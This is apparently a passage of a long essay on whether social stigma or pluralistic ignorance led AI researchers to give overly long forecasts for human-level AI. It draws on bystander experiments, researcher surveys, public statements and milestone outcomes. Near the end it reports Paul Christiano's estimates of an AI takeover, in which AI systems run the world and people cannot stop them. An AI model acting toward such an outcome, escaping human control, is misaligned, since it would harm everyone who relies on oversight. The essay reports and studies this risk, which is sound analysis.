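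People in an information cascade adopt a view because others seem to hold it, but they do believe it, so a confidential survey would find no gap between their private and public views. If researchers' private views matched their public ones, that would therefore be evidence against a taboo, but not evidence that the field had weighed the question well.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known argument that pluralistic ignorance affects AI starts from an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

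If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that the students didn't want to look panicky, so they tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who were also trying to seem calm. He thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it acceptable to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

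Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because people can always dispute what an advance in AI means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. He expected this disagreement, and researchers' fear of looking foolish, to last until AGI was very close or already here. Waiting for everybody to agree that it was time to worry would therefore mean waiting until it was too late.

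This was partly wrong, unless AGI is now very close. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio had publicly shortened their timelines, and many people took them seriously.

The experiment also doesn't quite show that people hide what they believe. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people who see others looking relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. Students who stayed in the room reportedly said they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. If they were telling the truth, they had adopted the group's opinion, as people do in a cascade, and asking them in private would have revealed no hidden fear.

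Yudkowsky's evidence about AI researchers came from a conference panel. Most of the famous researchers on it agreed that AGI was very far off, while two equally famous ones stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

Two panellists eventually replied, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other suggested Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% within two years. A new result reached about 70% within months. Language models got to about 90% in 2019, so the prediction may have narrowly held.

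The two silent panellists could have had short timelines, or they could have been bored, polite or unsure. Yudkowsky did not name them or report asking them. The hesitation after his question is more informative. He took it to mean that when the panellists said AGI was far away, they had not been forecasting but producing "socially desirable verbal behavior" to discourage hype. If he was right, they were hiding how little they knew, not a belief that AGI was near. But they could also have hesitated because it is often harder to name a specific limit than to see that a problem is a long way from being solved. A doctor may be confident that nobody will cure ageing soon without being able to say which treatment will fail next year.

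Yudkowsky also gave reasons why researchers might sincerely expect a long wait until just before AGI arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Wright wasn't trying to impress an audience or avoid criticism from colleagues. One of the essay's readers made the same point with a twenty-sided die. If you keep rolling until you get a one, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, even immediately before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive at random, an honest researcher could say for decades that it is decades away, and still be saying so just before it arrives.

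Grace (2021), the founder of AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but doubted that groups need an alarm. In her reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms*, she pointed out that alarms often don't work. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but the person sitting with actors still didn't leave. Ten people died when a Woolworths store in Britain burned in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals. Grace wasn't sure how well supported this explanation was. Some of her other evidence is also weak, including a month of tweets by people ignoring alarms.

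Grace mainly argued that concern usually builds gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Fear of seeming afraid slows this process but doesn't stop it. In the 1970s, scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In both cases, as far as she knew, a few people became concerned first and persuaded others, without any single event that made it acceptable to worry.

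She also thought that people feel less embarrassed when they can point to something other than their own judgement. It is easier to ask whether a colleague has seen GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, than to say that AI seems frightening. Evidence like this can help individuals whether or not everyone else has seen it.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of Grace's argument and answer that a gradual response may still come too late. But his account implies that researchers will keep misjudging each other's views until shortly before AGI arrives, while hers implies that they will gradually learn what their colleagues think.

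### Asking researchers about each other

Eight months after Grace's essay, a group of language researchers began a survey that could test this. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people who work on natural language processing, or NLP, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and then how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The group ran the survey partly because a young researcher might avoid an important topic in the mistaken belief that nobody else valued it.

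The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 were in the target group, having written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no neutral answer, but they could say that the question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough. They made their predictions in bands of 20 percentage points, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

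Of the respondents who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding the development, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. Among people who thought AGI was important, 74% saw recent progress towards it, compared with 37% of the rest. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined and asked people to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt.

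Respondents predicted that their colleagues would be split in much the same way, so they had a fairly good idea of how common these views were. They did far worse on some other statements, as these results from Michael and colleagues show:

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | similar |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | similar |
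| Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| NLP focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

Respondents' views on neighbouring sciences are a good example of pluralistic ignorance. Although 82% wanted more use of those sciences, respondents on average thought that only about half of the field agreed. If the same had been true of AGI, they would have predicted agreement well below 58%.

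Respondents to the survey were most wrong about scaling. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed that existing techniques, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. A taboo on bold claims about AI should make them seem rarer than they are, but this one seemed almost three times as popular as it was. Perhaps its supporters were unusually vocal. Researchers who doubted scaling in 2022 were more likely than those who believed in it to underestimate how many colleagues agreed with them.

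People who don't know an answer tend to guess near the middle, which could explain some of the errors, as Michael and colleagues point out. A respondent with no idea what colleagues thought might answer "about half" to every question. Those answers would be nearly right about AGI and badly wrong about scaling, as the actual predictions were. So the predictions can't show that researchers knew their colleagues' views well.

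They are still good evidence against a strong form of pluralistic ignorance. Someone who felt alone in taking AGI seriously would have predicted a low number, not about half. Respondents were willing to guess low when they thought a view was uncommon. On explainable models, they predicted 36% when the true figure was 50%. So by 2022, language researchers in general did not think nearly everyone around them dismissed AGI. This is a problem for Bensinger's explanation from the same year, which depended on researchers being slow to learn that their colleagues had changed their minds.

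There could still have been a taboo, since a researcher who knew that half the field took AGI seriously might avoid the subject because a supervisor belonged to the other half. Neither survey statement mentioned a date, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2100 could agree with both. Researchers may have felt free to call AGI important but afraid to say that it was ten years away. Michael and colleagues also warn that people's answers may be partly signals of which camp they belong to, rather than pure reports of belief.

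Americans were also overrepresented in the sample, making up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people often argue about AGI, so these respondents may have known more about the controversy than colleagues who never looked at Twitter.

The survey is even weaker evidence about the 2010s. By 2022 GPT-3 had been out for two years, and Michael and colleagues say that such models had prompted renewed discussion of AGI. People could have misjudged their colleagues badly in 2012 and corrected the mistake by 2022, as Grace would expect. At least half of the respondents had published their first NLP research in 2015 or later, so they could not have said much about the mood before then. The survey also missed anyone who had left the field because of that mood. A 2012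 survey with the same pairs of questions would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Interviews and letters

Interviews can reveal opinions that people would not put in a paper. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Most had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed reported the next year that 75% had said at some point in the interview that AGI would come eventually. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% gave one between 50 and 200 years away, though some gave more than one answer.

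About a quarter of all the interviewees expected AGI within 50 years, whereas a short timeline is 10 years. If many researchers had been hiding a belief that AGI was close, a private conversation with somebody who took the subject seriously was a good opportunity to say so, and few did. Gates's interest in the dangers of advanced AI could also have encouraged people to give earlier dates. But the interviewer was a stranger, and people who are used to avoiding a subject may keep avoiding it in an hour-long interview. The analysis also did not compare what each person said in the interview with what they had said in public.

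Letters and emails can show whether researchers expected more than they said publicly, but few from this period have been released. One of the most relevant emails came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, then one of OpenAI's main donors, that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was a real chance of waking up to AGI. He thought finding the algorithm might take another two to four years. Sam Altman had written in a 2015 blog post that superhuman AI was probably decades away.

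The difference is large, as someone who believes in the taboo would expect, but it is between two people writing two years apart about slightly different things. Sutskever also had a reason to give an early date in private, because he was arguing for heavy spending on hardware to a reader who could help pay for it. Letters between academics who wanted nothing from each other would be better evidence of what researchers expected.

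## What ended the silence: new results or prominent speakers?

At the end of 2018, Geoffrey Hinton still said that AGI was nowhere close. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had changed his mind. Other researchers also began to discuss human-level AI more openly in those years, and many moved their forecasts earlier.

If researchers had kept quiet because the evidence was weak, they would probably have started talking after technical results strengthened it. If stigma had kept them quiet, they would probably have started after prominent people spoke, even without new results, because a junior researcher could then raise the subject and name someone eminent who took it seriously.

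| Date | Technical result | Prominent speaker or statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk; Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | | Puerto Rico conference and open letter |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats a Go champion | |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause |
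| May 2023 | | Hinton leaves Google; statement on extinction risk |

In 2014 and 2015, famous people spoke up, although no recent result had impressed the public the way ChatGPT later did. In 2016 and 2020, there were striking results but no comparable group of speakers. Only in 2023 were both present, so the earlier years give some idea of the effect each could have alone.

### Famous outsiders and a careful letter

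Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that machines much smarter than people could be catastrophic if nobody had worked out how to control them. Musk recommended the book on Twitter. At MIT in October 2014, he said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and that by building it "we're summoning the demon". The UGA AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) says he arguably set off the flurry of articles that followed.

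Bensinger's 2022 explanation of the field's silence includes a story about why Musk succeeded where Hawking had not. Hawking had written a careful essay, and his obvious effort to sound sober suggested that the subject required caution. Musk spoke carelessly, and journalists rushed to report a gaffe, only to find that the public did not consider it one. The story is plausible, but it is about journalists and the public and offers no evidence about researchers.

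Some journalists kept mocking such warnings. When Bill Gates said in early 2015 that he too was worried about AI, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015". Gates, Musk and Hawking were easy targets because none of them was an AI researcher. Musk also seems to have found it riskier to predict when AGI would come than to warn of its dangers. He posted a comment on how soon it might come, which later disappeared. Readers of *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum discussion, guessed that he had deleted it himself.

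Researchers themselves spoke in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Krakovna co-founded, brought about 80 AI researchers, executives and other experts to Puerto Rico for four days. According to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a forum post, the organisers kept the conference secret until it was over. They also applied the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Both measures fit the idea of a taboo, though many ordinary policy meetings use the same rule.

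*2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), written for the institute, says that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter by the end. No technical result appeared during those four days, so if Conn's account is right, this is the period's best example of people speaking up because others did. The Cambridge research centre CSER counted just over 70 signatories on 11 January (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015), and more than 11,000 people eventually signed.

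The letter was mild, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and it gave no dates. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun could therefore sign alongside Legg, who expected human-level AI by about 2028. Oren Etzioni also signed, and the next year he published his survey under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat.

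The conference did make it easier to get money for safety research. Musk gave the institute $10 million, nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and 37 of them shared about $7 million in the first round. That many applications in a few months suggests that many researchers were willing to be associated with the subject once funding was available. However, Altman says that people ridiculed OpenAI's founders at the end of the same year for naming AGI as their goal. The speakers of 2014 and 2015 had made it respectable to study AI safety, but they had done much less for anyone who thought human-level AI was close.

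### Two results without famous speakers

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018), the consensus in the field had been that such a program was at least five to ten years away, so the win showed researchers that their forecasts could be far too pessimistic.

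This had little visible effect on long timelines. Etzioni's survey went out in the same month, and very few of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. One Fellow, quoted by BioEdge, wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Two years later the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from matching all of human cognition, and cited an overwhelming scientific consensus. The Cato Unbound essay, a reply to Calo, agreed that human-level AI was unlikely within a decade or two but argued that nobody could justify that much confidence about the distant future.

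Someone who followed the evidence could reasonably have changed their timeline only a little after AlphaGo, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program that plays it well can do nothing else. But those limits do not support the claim that human-level AI is at least a hundred years away.

GPT-3 was better evidence, because one model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had published a report in 2020 that gave about 2050 as her median date for AI that would transform the world. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote in 2022 that her timelines had become considerably shorter. She had also noticed that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in at least some parts of machine learning. Another forecaster, who had offered to bet against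 people with short timelines, described a similar change in *Updating my AI timelines* and gave technical reasons for it.

Neither Cotra nor the forum's readers were following a famous researcher who had changed his mind, since Hinton and Bengio had not yet spoken out. In the mid-2022 survey of language researchers, which also came before ChatGPT, most of those who took a side saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI. This is decent evidence that results could change opinions without prominent speakers. But Cotra and the forum's readers belonged to a community where short timelines carried very little stigma, so their experience can't show how freely a typical professor could have said the same thing.

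Doubt about deep learning was still respectable in 2022. Toner recalls in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that headlines about deep learning hitting a wall appeared very close to the launch of ChatGPT.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than people, but that most, including him, had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he credited the new language models, especially GPT-4, with changing his mind. He compared them with the models of five years earlier and imagined the same amount of progress happening again.

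Geoffrey Hinton left Google to escape the ordinary constraints of employment rather than a taboo. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he explained that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Any senior employee might feel reluctant to criticise an industry while working in it. Colleagues could also do little to hurt him, since he was 75, an emeritus professor and a Turing Award winner, whereas a doctoral student who said the same things had much more to lose.

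In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had once thought human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and came to think such systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all.

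GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought that its developers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He and others had argued in papers that this kind of deliberate reasoning would need something that existing models lacked, and he had been working for over two years on a method that might provide it. If models were improving without such a method, and one might soon be available too, human-level AI could be much closer than he had believed. He changed his forecast to five to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

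Bengio had read and understood a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, but he still believed that the danger was remote and that AI research was on a good course. Two language models later changed his timeline, which Russell's reputation and arguments had not done. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that new results mattered more than prominent speakers, although it comes from one man's memory a few months after the event.

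Bengio wrote that he had somehow looked the other way, and that people like to think of their work as good and will accept reassuring arguments that let them keep thinking so. He did not say that he had been afraid of his colleagues. He was describing motivated reasoning, which can make a forecaster's timeline too long even when nobody mocks or punishes the forecaster. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

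Other people kept quiet without the threat of any penalty, because they trusted the experts. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls an early idea about using the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying it and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know. He also thought it was modest to say that human-level AI might take thousands of years.

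### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Legg, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research, was the only one of the three Turing Award winners for deep learning who did not sign.

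In the preface to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It wanted to overcome this obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Worried researchers might each suspect that others worry too, but after seeing their names on one public list, they all know it and know that the others know it.

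Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him as saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance from the statement's organiser, and a count of who had said what before would strengthen it. Several of the best-known signatories had already voiced their concerns publicly. Russell had been warning people for years, and OpenAI's founders had written about the danger in their 2015 announcement. The description may fit less famous signatories better.

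The statement could still have helped such people. The researcher in the earlier example would gain 2 if right, lose 2 if wrong, and lose 1 just for raising the subject, and so speaks alone only when more than 75% sure. Critics can't easily single out one of 350 signatories, so the penalty for raising the subject falls almost to nothing. The statement contains no date or probability, so events can hardly prove a signatory wrong, and the loss for being wrong might fall to 0.2. If the gain stays at 2, because the researcher wants attention for the danger and doesn't mind sharing the credit, signing is worthwhile when the researcher is more than about 9% sure.

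The number of people who sign a statement can depend on the order in which organisers ask them. Suppose one eminent retired professor will sign alone, ten other professors will sign if somebody eminent has, and a hundred company employees will sign if at least ten professors have. An organiser who asks the employees first gets no signatures from them, while one who asks the retired professor, then the other professors, then the employees gets all 111. Roose reports that the Center showed its statement to Hinton and a few other prominent experts before the statement reached the companies, where some employees then signed it.

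The short text also let people who would have argued over a longer one agree. In March more than 1,000 people had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Hendrycks said he had avoided a long list of proposals because it would dilute the message. In the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, supporters hoped the statement would bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can safely express in public.

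The statement is easy to sign, but the signatures are weak evidence of anyone's timeline, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century can sign it, and so can one who expects catastrophe within five years. Critics also doubted the companies' motives, and one quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the statement "self-serving hype".

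### Why the order of events is not enough

Beliefs mostly changed after the new results. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4 and cited those models as their reasons. Hinton's public forecasts from before 2023 match what he later said he had believed, so he was probably not hiding a short timeline. On this account, the results made it safe for prominent people to speak. Their reputations then made it easier for others to speak, and the Center used Hinton's name for this purpose.

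But a researcher who fears stigma will also wait for results. In the example above, a lone researcher with no penalty for raising the subject would speak once the chance of being right passed 50%, and one who faced the penalty would wait for 75%. If new models raise the chance from 40% to 80% over several years, both start talking after technical progress, but the one who faces stigma starts later. The length of the delay is therefore better evidence about stigma than the order of events. Bengio's delay was short. He changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2023 and signed the pause letter in March. Nobody has measured the delay for researchers with less protection.

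Researchers' response to ChatGPT is also hard to explain by technical evidence alone. OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training early in 2022, and GPT-3 had been available for more than two years. Experts could have seen most of what ChatGPT would show by trying the earlier models carefully, though perhaps many of them had not, and ChatGPT made it easy. But over a hundred million people also used ChatGPT within months, so it worked rather like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. A researcher who was alarmed by it could mention something that every colleague had seen.

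The best way to separate the two explanations would have been to survey researchers between December 2022 and April 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before Hinton's resignation. None of the large surveys took place then. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that AI researchers' forecasts shortened by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 survey came after both the new models and the warnings.

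### The burden of proof

By 2025, different people had to defend their timelines. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, wrote that claiming anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be bold and require strong evidence. Her example was an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a probability of just over 10% for advanced AI by 2036.

When people with short timelines used to argue for preparing early, their opponents answered that there was no sign of very advanced AI in the next 30 years, and some dismissed the subject as science fiction. By 2025, some company heads expected very advanced AI within about two years, while many well-known sceptics expected it in 10 to 20 years, roughly the forecast that had once counted as bold. Toner thought even the sceptics' dates should be jarring. As an example of a long timeline, Forethought cites Ege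 Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for automating all remote work is 2045.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved even further. Forethought notes that within five years, their average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. The passage of time accounts for only about five years of that drop, so their predicted date moved about 40 years earlier.

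The burden shifted mainly among people who follow AI closely. A reader replying to *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* described a recent meeting where someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but also that AI people might not know how hard physics is.

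### Toronto, November 2026

By 2026, a speaker no longer needed to be famous for such warnings to reach a large audience. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same since 2023. Coxon's post got over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for one by Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. Neither explanation depends on the speaker's rank or on a new technical result.

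Two months later, Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in a Toronto theatre, with the insurer Manulife as presenting partner, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*. He told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to make sure it stayed under control, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter that gave no dates when he was a graduate student, and later helped to develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings. This time he gave dates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would run the world and people could not stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as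 possible. He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano gave technical reasons, pointing to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. On a podcast after the lectures, he also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Unlike Hinton, who had left an AI company in 2023 to speak freely, Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

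## Did stigma make expert forecasts too long?

Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI could have been too long for reasons unrelated to stigma. Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, and people often misjudge technologies that carry no stigma. To blame stigma, one has to show both that the forecasts were too long and that researchers would have given earlier dates if their colleagues had not looked down on such dates.

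The first part is hard to show because human-level AI, as the main surveys define it, has not arrived, so nobody can yet check how accurate researchers' dates for it were. But the same researchers gave dates for dozens of smaller milestones, and AI has now reached many of those.

It is hard to show that stigma made expert forecasts too long, because the main surveys promised anonymity or confidentiality. A researcher who was afraid of colleagues could still answer truthfully, so fear alone can't explain a long forecast. Stigma could have made the forecasts too long only if researchers with short timelines ignored the surveys or never entered the field, or if researchers had come to believe what respectable colleagues said.

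### What the surveys asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was one of the first surveys to compare different groups of experts. In 2012 and 2013, the two philosophers sent a short questionnaire to attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and members of the Greek AI association. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied.

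They avoided the usual vocabulary because they thought the notion of "human-level intelligence" "generates resistance" and that terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would link the questionnaire to particular groups. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead, and defined it as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This choice is modest evidence of stigma, since they expected some experts to react to the words before considering the question.

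The AGI attendees' median date for a 50% chance of such a machine was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. The median for all respondents was also 2040, partly because the AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

Müller and Bostrom also obtained the unpublished results of a 2006 poll of researchers who met at Dartmouth for the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 123 people answered on a wireless voting device. Of these, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. Only nine people chose 25 years or less. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a higher bar than doing most jobs, but the result suggests that many researchers of that period sincerely doubted that human-level AI was near.

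The largest surveys are a series led by Katja Grace. For the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They tightened the definition of high-level machine intelligence to require that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

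Each respondent gave three dates, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so if one person gave an 80% chance by some year and another gave 20%, their average was 50%. They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labour", the point when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

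AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it covered six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied to the 2023 survey, 15% of those contacted. The paper also recalculated the 2022 survey's forecast, which moved from 2059 to 2060.

| Survey | Share who replied | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation |
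|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. The second shift looks like a field correcting a mistake, but these dates can also move a long way for no obvious reason. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The respondents' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though machine learning had made plenty of progress.

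### How the milestones turned out

The milestones are a better test of accuracy. Each date in this table is the one by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots did this by 2023 |
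| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model did this in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | Largely reached by late 2026 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Well within the reach of coding agents by 2026 |
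| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

Researchers' forecasts about coding were fairly accurate. They were about three years too late for simple programs and perhaps two or three years too late for the payment website. Models now often finish jobs much harder than building such a site.

The researchers' 2016 forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. The Putnam is an undergraduate competition so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, when the best human score had been 90. The researchers had expected this to happen 25 years later than it did.

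Their forecast for research mathematics was off by even more, judging by the hundreds of AI results that Christiano cited in Toronto. A strict judge might not count the milestone as met yet, because it also requires a system to choose which theorems to prove, and many of these results answer questions that people posed. The same judge might ask how much people helped with the Riemann hypothesis, since the 2023 survey specified a solution without human input. But a forecast of 2050 would be much too late even if AI needed several more years to work alone.

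Some forecasts were too short. Researchers expected robots to be able to fold laundry sooner than they could. In 2016 the researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. This did not happen, though events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

Researchers' forecasts were too long for most of what language models have learned to do, by a few years in coding and by decades in mathematics. These errors weaken the case that stigma was the main cause. A colleague might laugh at someone who predicted human-level AI by 2030, but few people risked their careers by predicting when a computer would do well in a student competition. If researchers were off by 25 years on a question that carried little or no stigma, they could have been equally wrong about human-level AI even without stigma.

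### Two wordings, 77 years apart

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, experts forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. For machines doing every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only at 122 years. The survey's two main questions should have produced similar dates, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

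The gap of 77 years is larger than any effect that anyone has attributed to stigma. It can't be due to stigma itself, because an early answer to either question would be about equally bold. The gap was still 69 years in 2023, when Grace and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for it. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. They may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although they were told not to.

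Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents in 2023 were given a probability and supplied a date ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The other half were given a date and supplied a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group's forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

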